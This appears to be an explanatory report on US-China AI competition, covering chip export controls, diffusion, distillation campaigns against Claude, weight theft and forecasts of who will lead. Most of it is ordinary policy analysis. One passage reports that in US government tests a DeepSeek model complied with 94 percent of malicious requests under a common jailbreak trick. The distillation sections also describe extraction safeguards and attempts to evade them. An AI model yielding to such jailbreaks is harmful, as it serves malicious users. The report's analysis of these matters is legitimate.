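Supporters of the export controls point to complaints from Chinese AI executives. According to Anthropic, executives at leading Chinese AI companies have named compute as a main constraint and blamed the controls for it. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company said that getting restricted American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect. The controls also limit the chips China can make. Without the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds, China's main chip manufacturer fits about half as many transistors into a given area as its Taiwanese competitor TSMC.

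Critics reply that the controls push China to build an industry that will no longer need American chips. Heffernan reports that Beijing has told new state-funded data-centre projects to use only domestic chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2026 that his company had "really largely conceded" the Chinese market. According to Epoch AI, this could help Huawei, because developers who can't get Nvidia chips use Huawei's Ascend chips, find their faults and help fix them, which makes the next generation easier to use. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips are starting to power training as well as everyday use. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) criticises the belief in Washington that the United States can make its advantage permanent.

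The controls reduce the compute China has today, but they also give it a stronger reason to make its own chips. The important question is how soon the second effect could outweigh the first. Huawei is currently short of memory, not customers, so the extra demand from the controls can't raise its output much until China makes more memory. Selling China more American chips might not weaken Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency, since Beijing discouraged companies from buying H200s when they became available. But such sales could add a lot of compute. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

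Both sides include companies with money at stake. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use them. Epoch AI's projections favour the supporters' case for the rest of this decade. Even if Chinese memory production grew about 18-fold by the end of 2030, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. The critics' case is stronger after 2030, when Huawei plans to sell AI chips with stacked layers of circuits and China may have its own advanced chipmaking machines.

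## Can a country lead without the best models?

The American advantage in chips matters most if having the best models determines which country leads. Some scholars and policymakers think wide use matters more. If they are right, a country loses less by slowing frontier development, because it can keep spreading the models it already has.

### Ding's argument about spreading technology

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions were those that spread new technologies through their economies, even when others had invented them. He focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and computers, which keep improving and have uses in most industries. The industry that makes a new technology is only a small part of an economy. A country that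 dominates that industry may therefore gain less than one where every other industry uses the technology.

Suppose country A's AI raises output by 10 percent wherever people use it, but only a fifth of the economy uses it. A's total output rises by 2 percent. Country B's weaker AI raises output by 8 percent, but half the economy uses it, so B's total output rises by 4 percent.

Ding thinks how fast a technology spreads depends mainly on how many people can adapt it to ordinary businesses, and that a few brilliant inventors aren't enough. Mechanics' institutes taught these skills in evening lectures during Britain's industrial revolution, and universities taught them in computer science degrees in the computer age.

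One of his cases is Japan in the 1980s. Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics and other fast-growing industries, but Japan did not overtake the United States. The older theory that leadership comes from such industries implied that it would. Computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy, which had a productivity boom in the 1990s.

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) collects reviews that question both this case and the wider theory, along with a reply by Ding. One reviewer, David Kang, thinks Japan fell behind because it had far fewer people than the United States and failed to reform its economy. Ding replies that in the early 1990s Japan's output reached 71 percent of America's, and its output per person about 85 percent. That shows Japan was a serious rival, but it doesn't rule out failed reforms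 as the reason it fell back.

Daniel Drezner objects that the theory is hard to apply in advance, since nobody can be sure which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose, and the gains can take decades to appear. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI might be different because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. If AI systems could adapt themselves to each business, a shortage of engineers would matter much less. Ding told the think tank ECIPE (2025) that his book is about how technology would have made Britain the economic leader, if technology drove its rise, and doesn't try to fully explain why Britain became a great power.

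People often use the diffusion argument to explain how China could win with weaker models. But Ding himself concludes that the United States is better placed to train the people needed to spread AI. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from his newsletter ChinAI, points out that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.

### The argument for having the best model

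Anthropic ranks model intelligence above its other three fronts (adoption at home, distribution abroad and resilience) because it expects the most capable models to cause the largest shifts in power, and because better models attract more users. On this view, a country that stops building the best models will eventually lose its advantage in adoption too.

Anthropic also expects military advantages to come quickly. It thinks a government could field a new capability, such as coordinating a swarm of drones, within weeks. Ding, who rejects Anthropic's timeline, found that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mostly by changing communications, transport and logistics. Even AI companies have to reorganise their work around AI. Three engineers at OpenAI who built a product entirely from AI-written code spent every Friday for a time cleaning up that code.

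In cybersecurity, the evidence favours Anthropic. With access to Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. They could do this without any change in the rest of the economy. Using a weaker model more widely might not have helped, because some tasks require a minimum level of capability. In the joint British and American test of attacks on Chrome, for example, Kimi K3 built no working attacks.

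Ding's argument is more convincing for economic growth, which depends on millions of people changing how they work. A country with the second-best models could therefore have the more productive economy but still be vulnerable to cyberattacks from the country with the best models.

The American and Chinese strategies, which JPMorganChase calls two different bets, roughly follow this division. The bank's geopolitics centre argues that for most everyday uses, people will choose a model that is 90 percent as capable as the best one but far cheaper. Each new user also produces data and feedback that can improve the next model. But the centre accepts that the American strategy could succeed if the most valuable customers insist on the best models.

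### Who uses AI more?

Microsoft publishes the most widely quoted comparison of public AI use. Its researchers estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a given period. According to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), they start with anonymised data from Windows devices and adjust for differences in devices and internet access.

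In the second quarter of 2026, 33.0 percent of working-age Americans used AI, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). That put the United States 21st in the world. The United Arab Emirates came first with 73.3 percent and Singapore second with 64.3 percent, ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* reports. Neither country builds frontier models, so a country doesn't need the best developers to use AI widely.

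The same researchers put the United States at 26.3 percent and China at 15.4 percent in 2025, according to THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). But China has about four times as many people, so even the lower rate implies more than twice as many users. Microsoft's figure for China is probably too low, because ETN reports that the company doesn't yet count some newer AI services and expects a broader measure to raise China's rate in particular. In these figures, someone who asked a chatbot one question also counts the same as someone who works with AI all day.

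Estimates of AI use in American businesses depend on what surveys count. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that 17 to 20 percent of firms used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. Large firms use it more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that the 18 percent of firms using AI around the end of 2025 employed 32 percent of workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the business data with a separate survey of individuals, in which about 41 percent used generative AI for work.

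Comparisons over time can also mislead. In November 2025, the Census Bureau broadened its survey question from whether firms used AI to produce goods or services to whether they used it in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Part of any increase in reported AI use across that date could come from the broader question.

The evidence on AI use by Chinese businesses is less direct. Beijing's AI+ programme promotes AI across the economy, but a government target doesn't show how many firms use the technology or what they gain from it. Businesses often get AI through cloud services, so China's low rate of cloud use suggests that many firms there still make limited use of AI.

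### Who supplies the rest of the world?

JPMorganChase cites estimates that worldwide downloads of Chinese models caught up with downloads of American ones in 2025. But a RAND study of web traffic in 135 countries, described by the Council on Foreign Relations, found that American services still received 93 percent of visits to chatbot websites in August 2025. China's share rose by ten percentage points to 13 percent in the two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model, then settled at about 6 percent.

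Both figures can be right. Most leading American models aren't available to download, so download counts leave out America's strongest products. Website visit counts leave out people who use a Chinese model through another company's app or on their own computers. The American search company Perplexity, for example, has offered its subscribers Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Anthropic says that large businesses still use Chinese open-weight models less than closed frontier models.

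Chinese models have spread furthest where American companies are weak or absent. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* found DeepSeek most popular in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, and growing fast in Africa, where Huawei helps promote it. China can also sell AI through the cloud services and telecommunications networks it has built in Asia, Africa and Latin America. The Trump administration wants to export American chips, models and software as a package.

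RAND warns that the American share could fall quickly because users can easily switch between models. The warning also applies to China, since DeepSeek lost about half its peak share within months.

### How rankings combine the indicators

Some organisations combine measures like these into a single ranking. Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool puts dozens of indicators, such as research papers, private investment and notable models, on a common scale and calculates a weighted average for each country. Users can change the weights, which can change the ranking.

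In this invented example, two countries have scores out of 100 on three indicators.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Best models | 100 | 80 |
| Compute | 100 | 40 |
| Use of AI | 40 | 90 |
| **Average with equal weights** | **80** | **70** |
| **Average if use counts for half** | **70** | **75** |

With equal weights, A scores ten points higher than B. If use counts for half the total and the other two indicators for a quarter each, B scores five points higher, though neither country has changed. The choice of weights depends on whether one agrees more with Anthropic or with Ding, so a ranking can't settle that argument.

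Anyone ranking countries also has to choose between totals and per-person figures. The UAE leads the world in the share of people who use AI, but it has far fewer users than the United States or China.

For JPMorganChase's scorecard, analysts judge which country has the advantage in policy, hardware, models, finance, energy, society and the economy, and military and security matters, and which way each area is moving. They conclude that the United States leads overall, but that China is gaining in the areas where shifts are hardest to reverse. This method can include factors that are hard to measure, but because it has no numerical weights, readers can't recalculate the result with different priorities.

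### Could a third country or bloc lead?

The table compares other possible leaders with the United States and China. The figures on public use come from Microsoft's estimates for the first half of 2026, except China's, which is from 2025. JPMorganChase provides the data-centre figures and most of the chipmaking entries.

| Country or region | Public use of AI | Data-centre capacity (gigawatts) | Strengths in the chip supply chain |
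|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 33% | 53.7 | Chip design, design software, some chipmaking machines |
| China | 15% | 31.9 | Critical minerals, older types of packaging |
| European Union | 31% in Germany, 50% in Ireland | 11.9 | Lithography machines (Netherlands), wafers (Germany) |
| United Kingdom | 42% | 2.6 | Chip design |
| Japan | 25% | 6.6 (with South Korea) | Wafers, chemicals, light-sensitive coatings |
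| South Korea | 41% | 6.6 (with Japan) | Memory chips |
| Gulf states | 73% in the UAE | 1.1 (whole Middle East) | Helium (Qatar) |

The European Union has about a tenth of the world's data-centre capacity, but this counts every kind of data centre and is a poor guide to its share of AI chips. By the same measure, the United States has only 1.7 times as much as China, far below its advantage in AI compute. RAND's estimate for 2025 puts the share of AI compute outside the United States and China at only 11 percent. Even if the EU had all of that, it would need seven times as much to match the United States. The EU plans to build very large AI computing centres, which it calls gigafactories, but it is starting far behind.

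The Council on Foreign Relations says Europe aims to be a "smart second mover" that uses AI well in fields such as robotics, healthcare and industrial automation without leading its development. Public use of AI is higher in France and Ireland than in the United States, but businesses are less enthusiastic. In a European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms in late 2025, only 7 percent said they used AI significantly, and 27 percent didn't use it at all. Adoption also varies by country, with Danish businesses eight times as likely to use AI as Romanian ones.

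The Gulf states have money, energy and land, and their governments are pushing AI adoption hard. The UAE wants AI agents to deliver half of its federal government services within two years, according to The National's *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (2026). Saudi Arabia has launched a $100 billion AI programme. But both countries need foreign technology. Microsoft and OpenAI are partners in the UAE's largest data-centre project, and 35,000 government employees in Abu Dhabi use Microsoft's Copilot. The 2026 war with Iran also showed how easily a conflict can disrupt the region's trade.

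Other countries have power because chipmakers need them. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips with machines from ASML in the Netherlands, and Japan makes about 90 percent of two materials essential for making chips. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have used this power against China by joining the American export controls.

None of these countries has both the compute and the developers to lead in frontier models, but several could gain a lot by using other countries' models well. Some could also affect how fast the leaders advance. If Taiwan stopped supplying advanced chips, American developers would soon struggle to expand their compute. But stopping would badly damage Taiwan's economy and antagonise the United States, for which access to those chips is one reason to protect Taiwan from China.

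## How much do followers gain from the leader's work?

Using a model that ChinaTalk describes, the think tank IFP estimates that the best Chinese developers have so few chips that they should be about 13 months behind the best American ones. They are actually about seven months behind. IFP attributes this to distillation, which it says closes roughly half the gap that compute would otherwise create. The evidence for that estimate is thin, and distillation is only one of the ways a follower gains from the leader's work.

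### How a follower catches up

American developers now teach their models many of the most valuable skills through reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems many times, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. This takes a lot of compute. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American companies spend more than half their computing resources on such methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower that distils the leader's model can train on the finished solutions and skip many of the failed attempts. DeepSeek, for example, trained a small model on 800,000 examples generated by its own best model, which raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 percent.

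Ideas also spread through published research, gossip and researchers who change employers. Sometimes followers only need to know that something can be done. Anson Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came fairly close to matching it within seven months, before DeepMind had published the details. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies built their own within months. But copying an idea still takes time and compute. A new training run might last three months, and MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese startups, use more compute on experiments than on their final training runs.

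A follower that waits a few months can also pay much less for datasets and reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks that a model can practise on). ChinaTalk therefore suspects that fast-following as a whole is worth somewhat more than the 6.5 months that IFP attributes to distillation.

A follower can also steal the leader's methods, or the model itself.

### Turning compute into months

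IFP converts its 16 to 1 ratio between top developers' compute into a lead of 13 months, using the past relationship between compute and capability. The simplest rule that fits these figures is that every doubling of the compute advantage adds the same number of months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. For a compute advantage of R to 1,

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(R)

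The logarithm appears because compute grows exponentially. Suppose both developers' effective compute grows by the same factor, g, every year. The follower reaches the leader's present level when its effective compute has grown R-fold, which takes log R ÷ log g years. If a 16-fold increase takes 13 months, g is 16^(12/13), or about 13. That could happen if, for example, developers used four times as much compute each year and better algorithms made that compute a little over three times as effective.

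80,000 Hours says distillation is equivalent to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, which fits the rule. Four times as many chips is two doublings, or 6.5 months. That reduces the advantage from 16 to 1 to 4 to 1, which leaves a lead of 6.5 months.

The table applies the rule to three of the published compute ratios, with different assumptions about distillation.

| Compute advantage | Lead without distillation | Lead if distillation is like having twice the chips | Lead if it is like having four times the chips |
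|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 1 (IFP, top developers) | 13.0 months | 9.8 months | 6.5 months |
| 9 to 1 (Parrack, countries) | 10.3 months | 7.1 months | 3.8 months |
| 3.5 to 1 (Parrack, one developer in each country) | 5.9 months | 2.6 months | None |

IFP's result of 6.5 months is close to the observed average of seven. A 9-fold advantage with a much smaller gain from distillation gives a similar result, so the match shows that IFP's numbers are plausible together but not how much distillation contributes. The match also depends on which gap we compare, since ChinaTalk's estimate of nine months, which allows for unreleased models, is 2.5 months longer than IFP's result. The seven-month figure was already well known, so matching it is weaker evidence than predicting it would have been.

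The bottom right cell shows a limit of the rule. If distillation worked like extra chips, a follower with enough compute could overtake the leader by copying it. But ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly thinks that distilling Claude only reproduces what Claude can already do, so ByteDance could keep closing the gap but would struggle to get ahead. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he banned his company's AI division from distilling other companies' models partly for this reason and partly to avoid angering the White House.

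### How uncertain is the 6.5 months?

IFP based its figure partly on DeepSeek's experiments with R1, its reasoning model from January 2025, in which smaller models learned from R1's outputs. Ho found that on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, these distilled models did as well as ordinary models trained with several times as much compute. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the saving was at least a hundredfold. Under the rule above, a threefold saving corresponds to five months and a hundredfold saving to almost 22, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of test.

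Ho thinks the larger figure is misleading, because distilled models often do well on a few benchmarks and worse elsewhere. He tentatively guesses that, across a broad range of skills, distillation gives a several-fold saving, but less than tenfold. That range is still wide, since a twofold saving would be worth about three months and an eightfold saving almost ten.

The gain also shrinks if the student is much smaller than its teacher. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, a high-school mathematics competition. Models distilled from it scored 72.6 percent with 32 billion parameters and 28.9 percent with 1.5 billion. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* argues that export controls also limit distillation, because companies with fewer chips can't train such large students. If so, the simple rule is wrong to assume that distillation multiplies a follower's compute by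 a fixed amount.

The same IFP report estimates that a 10-fold compute advantage gives a lead of about eight months, and that stopping distillation could add another seven. That makes 15 months without distillation, compared with 11 under the rule above. IFP attributes the seven months to an industry estimate, which appears to come from Anthropic. The Hindustan Times reports a similar estimate from Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, that the gap could almost double without distillation. The two estimates may rely on much of the same evidence.

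The 6.5 months may also overstate what Chinese developers would lose without distillation, because they could replace some of the data. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, argues that China has plenty of experts who could write training data of the same quality, and that distillation is mainly cheaper and easier. The essay also describes distilled data as mostly a starting point, with the largest improvements coming from the reinforcement learning that follows, which Chinese companies have to do themselves.

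### The campaigns that American companies have disclosed

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese startups, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) said the companies had used more than 24,000 accounts and had broken the terms of service. MiniMax collected about 13 million of the exchanges and focused on agentic coding. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens (pieces of words), while DeepSeek's R1 experiments needed about 4 billion.

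In September, Anthropic reported much larger numbers. It said five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. It attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba, which it said had targeted software engineering and long tasks. OpenAI and Google have described similar campaigns, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

Message counts are a poor measure of how much the models improved. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the effect of the February campaigns very mixed, and notes that developers often use another company's model just to clean up and refine data they already have.

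Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations, and it wants Congress to make industrial-scale distillation illegal. But some of the evidence comes from other sources. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that distilling American models had spread from research into mainstream industry. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*, in The Straits Times, reports these findings, including that Chinese companies and universities used OpenAI's models to make training data for Alibaba's Qwen. Chinese models also sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT.

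Several leading Chinese developers dispute that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. When American officials raised the issue in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, though they said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) also calls it a widely accepted industry practice. It does have ordinary uses, and CNAS (2026) notes that OpenAI offers customers tools for distilling its own models. But the Chinese companies are accused of doing it covertly, on a huge scale and against the terms they had agreed to.

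### Can companies stop distillation?

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from customers and use automated systems to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic also charges for requests that Claude refuses as suspected distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. It says the measures may cost it 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. OpenAI says testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning has fallen from 54 percent to less than 1 percent.

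If the measures keep working, they could remove much of the follower's advantage. But Anthropic can only count the distillation it detects, and it expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. Even a small fraction of the data could still be useful. One percent of 180 million messages is 1.8 million, more than twice the number of examples DeepSeek used in its R1 experiments, although DeepSeek's examples included the full reasoning, which makes them more valuable.

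Coding ability is especially hard to protect from copying. A customer who uses Claude to write software has to see the code and most of the steps Claude takes, even if its reasoning stays hidden. A follower can run the code to check that it works and train on the successful examples. In ChinaTalk's view, coding is where Chinese companies have gained most from American models. Some resellers in the large grey market for Claude access also sell their customers' conversations as training data.

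Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the restrictions could widen the gap from 3–6 months to nine months. In late November, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on Artificial Analysis' index, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. It is too early to attribute that 18-point gap to the restrictions, because Anthropic had just released a much better model, the index had recently changed, and Chinese companies were losing access to rented chips at the same time.

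### Do Chinese companies stay close through better methods?

The opposing view is that Chinese developers are close to the frontier largely because they use their chips well. Kyle Chan wrote in testimony to a congressional committee that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and doesn't fully explain China's progress. Chinese researchers have published real innovations that American researchers recognise, such as DeepSeek's Multi-head Latent Attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs. Brookings argues that efficiency is more central to research in China than in the United States, largely because Chinese companies have fewer chips.

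Epoch AI also estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute OpenAI used for o1, although the figure for o1 is very speculative. By the rule above, a tenfold reduction corresponds to almost 11 months. But OpenAI had already shown that reasoning models worked, so some of that reduction came from following OpenAI.

Ho accepts that a shortage of chips can push companies to take risks on more efficient methods. He doubts that this makes them better at finding new methods overall, because the richest companies can run more experiments and hire more of the best people. OpenAI and Google developed many of the most important advances, including reasoning models and the designs that modern language models use. American companies can also copy what Chinese companies publish. If both sides adopt a method that doubles efficiency, the compute ratio between them stays the same.

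This is a good reason to doubt that Chinese companies could make up a 10-fold shortage of compute through efficiency alone, but it doesn't rule out a smaller advantage. If they got twice as much out of each chip, they would gain 3.25 months, half of what IFP attributes to distillation. Current evidence is too weak to separate the effect of such an efficiency advantage from that of distillation.

### A lead that someone can steal

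Distillation only works on models that the follower can use, so a developer can protect its strongest models from it by keeping them internal. Internal models can still be stolen, though, and a thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole model without having to train it. IFP says that well-resourced state-backed hackers can already steal weights and that AI companies can't currently stop them. Parrack cites a similar warning from a 2024 RAND study, and calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China could take most of it overnight.

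IFP wants the government to develop security standards for frontier models and test those standards in a secure data centre. RAND estimates that a secure data centre for running models would cost $37 million to $50 million as a small prototype and $277 million to $345 million at full scale. Even the full-scale version would cost far less than the data centres that frontier companies are building, which cost tens of billions of dollars each. Securing all the computers that a company uses to develop new models would be a much larger task.

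A follower that stole the leader's weights would match the leader on the day of the theft, but it would still need chips to run the model and train better ones. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* defends a scenario in which China steals both weights and research secrets but never fully catches up, because it has less compute. How long the thief keeps pace also depends on what the stolen model can do. A model that could do AI research by itself would help the thief build the next one, and IFP expects foreign governments to make stealing such a model a priority.

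## How do analysts forecast who will lead?

Analysts forecast who will lead mainly by extending past trends, modeling the effect of inputs such as chips, writing scenarios, or asking experts.

| Method | Good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Extending trends | Short forecasts while conditions stay the same | Very different curves can fit the same past |
| Modelling inputs | Estimating the effect of a change, such as tighter chip controls | The answer depends on how the modeller links inputs to progress |
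| Scenarios | Working out how several decisions could combine | Often no probabilities, and the writer chooses the futures |
| Surveys | Finding out how much experts disagree | The answer depends on who replies and what the question was |

The forecasts differ most over whether AI that does AI research will let the leader pull away.

### Trends and inputs

The best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, so a simple forecast is that the lag will still be about seven months in 2027. Bloomberg Intelligence's figures suggest a different forecast. The gap in scores it reported shrank from 9 percent in May 2026 to 3 percent in October, or 1.2 points a month, and if it kept shrinking at that rate, China would catch up around the end of the year. But in late November the best Chinese model was 18 points behind on Artificial Analysis' index.

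Epoch AI faced a similar problem when it tested whether AI progress as a whole had sped up. It prepared the data in four ways and fitted eight curves to each version, the slowest of which was a straight line. One of the four versions guards against mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress.

Forecasts based on inputs such as chips can account for changing conditions better. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, starts from an estimate that the United States has 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China 15 percent. But it argues that a lead depends on how many chips a single project controls. In its scenario, China gathers 10 percent of the world's compute into one national project, while the leading American company has 15 to 20 percent. The American advantage is therefore 5 to 1 between the countries but at most 2 to 1 between the top developers, and China stays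 three to six months behind through 2028. The group expects the American lead to shrink to almost nothing by 2030 if export controls are weakly enforced, but thinks a large lead could last until 2035 or beyond if enforcement is strong.

Forecasting models are only as reliable as their assumptions. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) predicts how quickly AI will become able to complete longer tasks, and assumes that compute, rather than research labour, limits progress. The forecast therefore fails if AI systems can speed up progress by finding better algorithms without more chips.

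### Anthropic's two futures for 2028

Anthropic's policy paper of May 2026 describes two possible worlds in 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its controls. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is still growing. When an American company makes a major advance in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. The United States also has more leverage to get Beijing to cooperate on AI governance.

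In the other scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Chinese companies have kept distilling American models and using restricted chips abroad, and the US government has loosened its controls on chip sales. China deploys its slightly weaker models faster than the United States deploys its own. Huawei and Alibaba run cheap models in data centres around the world, especially in poorer countries.

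Anthropic thinks three policies will determine which of these futures happens. It says the United States should cut off access to smuggled chips, rented chips and chipmaking machines, act against distillation, and promote exports of American AI.

Anthropic doesn't explain how it arrived at 12 to 24 months. By IFP's estimates, ending distillation completely would bring the lead to about 13 months. But under the same simple rule for converting compute into months, a 24-month lead would require about 170 times as much compute as its rivals have. So 24 months is plausible only if something else speeds up the leader, such as AI doing much of the research.

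Anthropic also argues that a neck-and-neck race would weaken safety on both sides. In a February 2025 ChinaTalk interview, Amodei suggested that a country two years ahead could spend six months of its lead on safety. As evidence that Chinese developers are less careful, Anthropic notes that only three of the top 13 Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In US government tests, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures are good evidence that Chinese safeguards are weaker, but not that close competition is the cause, since American developers compete just as closely with one another.

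Anthropic would gain commercially from all three policies, since they would hold back its Chinese competitors and help it sell its models abroad.

### Ding's objections

Two weeks later, Jeffrey Ding published seven objections in ChinAI. One is that armies and businesses absorb new technology slowly. The strongest of the others concern timing, the choice of scenarios and safety.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ding asks why the date has moved to 2028, and jokes that such AI is always two years away. The change is smaller than he suggests, because Anthropic expects the technology "to have arrived" by 2028, which is compatible with 2027. But he is right that the case for strict export controls depends on the date. If AI takes a decade or more to affect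 national power, China has time to build its own chip industry, and the controls may have encouraged it to do so.

Supporters of the controls largely accept this. Amodei told ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, but that the critical period would come by 2030 at the latest. AI Futures Project agrees that China would be in a strong position if the decisive advances came in the 2030s.

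Ding also calls the choice between Anthropic's two futures false, and late 2026 has features of both. The United States has restricted chip rental in foreign data centres, and American companies have made distillation harder, as in Anthropic's better future. But the United States has also opened the way for sales of H200s, and the best Chinese models were about half a year behind at the end of the summer, as in the worse future. Anthropic doesn't say how likely either future is or describe anything in between.

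Ding isn't convinced that a large American lead produces better safety outcomes. He warns that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation with China, especially if chips could help verify an agreement on AI. Anthropic, by contrast, expects talks to go best when the United States has a large lead. Neither offers much evidence about how China would respond.

Ding also objects, less convincingly, to Anthropic's claim that if a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos first, the Chinese government would have had first access to it. He concedes that the claim has "some validity" because Chinese rules require companies to report software vulnerabilities, but it is unclear whether the rules cover AI developers.

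### What foreign-policy experts expect

Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report a survey the Council on Foreign Relations ran between April and June 2026. The council emailed its own members and those of a network of foreign-policy institutes, and received 362 responses. Of the respondents who gave their background, 84 percent lived in North America, 41 percent were 65 or older, and only 17 percent worked mainly in AI or computer science.

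Survey respondents forecast how many actors would be able to build frontier AI in 2035, on a scale from two or three to dozens. Forty-six percent expected concentration and 54 percent expected the ability to spread. Most chose a position well towards one end and only 10 percent were near the middle, so an average would reflect few respondents' views. Sixty-one percent of those aged 35 to 49 expected concentration, compared with only 32 percent of those 65 or older. Weighting the three main age groups equally would have raised the overall share expecting concentration only to about 49 percent.

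More than 60 percent of respondents said a government takeover of a frontier AI company or a serious accident would lead to concentration. More than 65 percent thought the release of a major open model or an alliance of developing countries to share compute would have the opposite effect. Fifty-three percent said a conflict between the United States and China would increase concentration.

The survey shows that informed people clearly disagree about whether followers will keep up at all. It is less useful for forecasting which country will lead, because it had no question about that. Even if only two or three developers can build frontier models in 2035, they could all be American, or one could be Chinese and far ahead.

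### Would AI researchers widen the lead?

RAND describes two views of whether an early lead in artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) would last. In one, rivals invest and imitate, so the lead erodes, as early leads in new technologies usually have. In the other, the technology lets the leader keep its lead permanently.

The second view usually relies on compounding. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that once AI does much of the research, a better model helps build the next one sooner, and that model speeds up the one after it. This loop is called recursive self-improvement (RSI). Anthropic expects a lead in compute to strengthen it.

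But compounding alone doesn't lengthen the lag. Suppose progress doubles in speed every year and the follower reaches each stage seven months after the leader. The gap in capability then doubles each year, from 8 points on Epoch's index to 16 and then 32, while the lag stays at seven months. So a constant lag could still become much more dangerous for the follower.

For the lag itself to grow, the leader has to get through each stage faster than the follower does. Parrack estimates that a top American developer's 3.5 to 1 advantage in compute could make its research about 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart's when both have equally capable AI. That is roughly a square-root rule:

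research speed advantage ≈ √(compute advantage)

If research speed rises with the square root of compute, a developer with 3.5 times the compute goes 1.87 times as fast, and going twice as fast takes four times the compute. Speed rises more slowly than compute because research is hard to divide up, and some experiments can't start until others have finished.

Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and takes 12 months to get from capability level A to level B. The follower reaches A seven months after the leader, then needs 12 × 1.9 ≈ 23 months to reach B. It therefore reaches B 18 months after the leader (7 + 23 − 12), in the middle of Anthropic's range. The table shows how much this gap depends on fast-following.

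| Value of fast-following to the follower | Leader's speed advantage | Lag at level B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 times | 18 months |
| Like having twice the chips | 1.3 times | 11 months |
| Like having four times the chips | None (0.9 times) | 6 months |

The lag didn't grow steadily between 2023 and 2025, although the United States had far more compute. Fast-following probably made up for much of the difference, and AI was doing little of the research then. Parrack's rule could describe the next few years better than the last few, but only if American companies also stop their methods from leaking.

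AI Futures Project doubts that leaks can be stopped completely, and thinks they are the reason all the large developers are within about a year of each other. If a government tried to enforce extreme secrecy by moving researchers to a military base and taking away their phones, many would quit.

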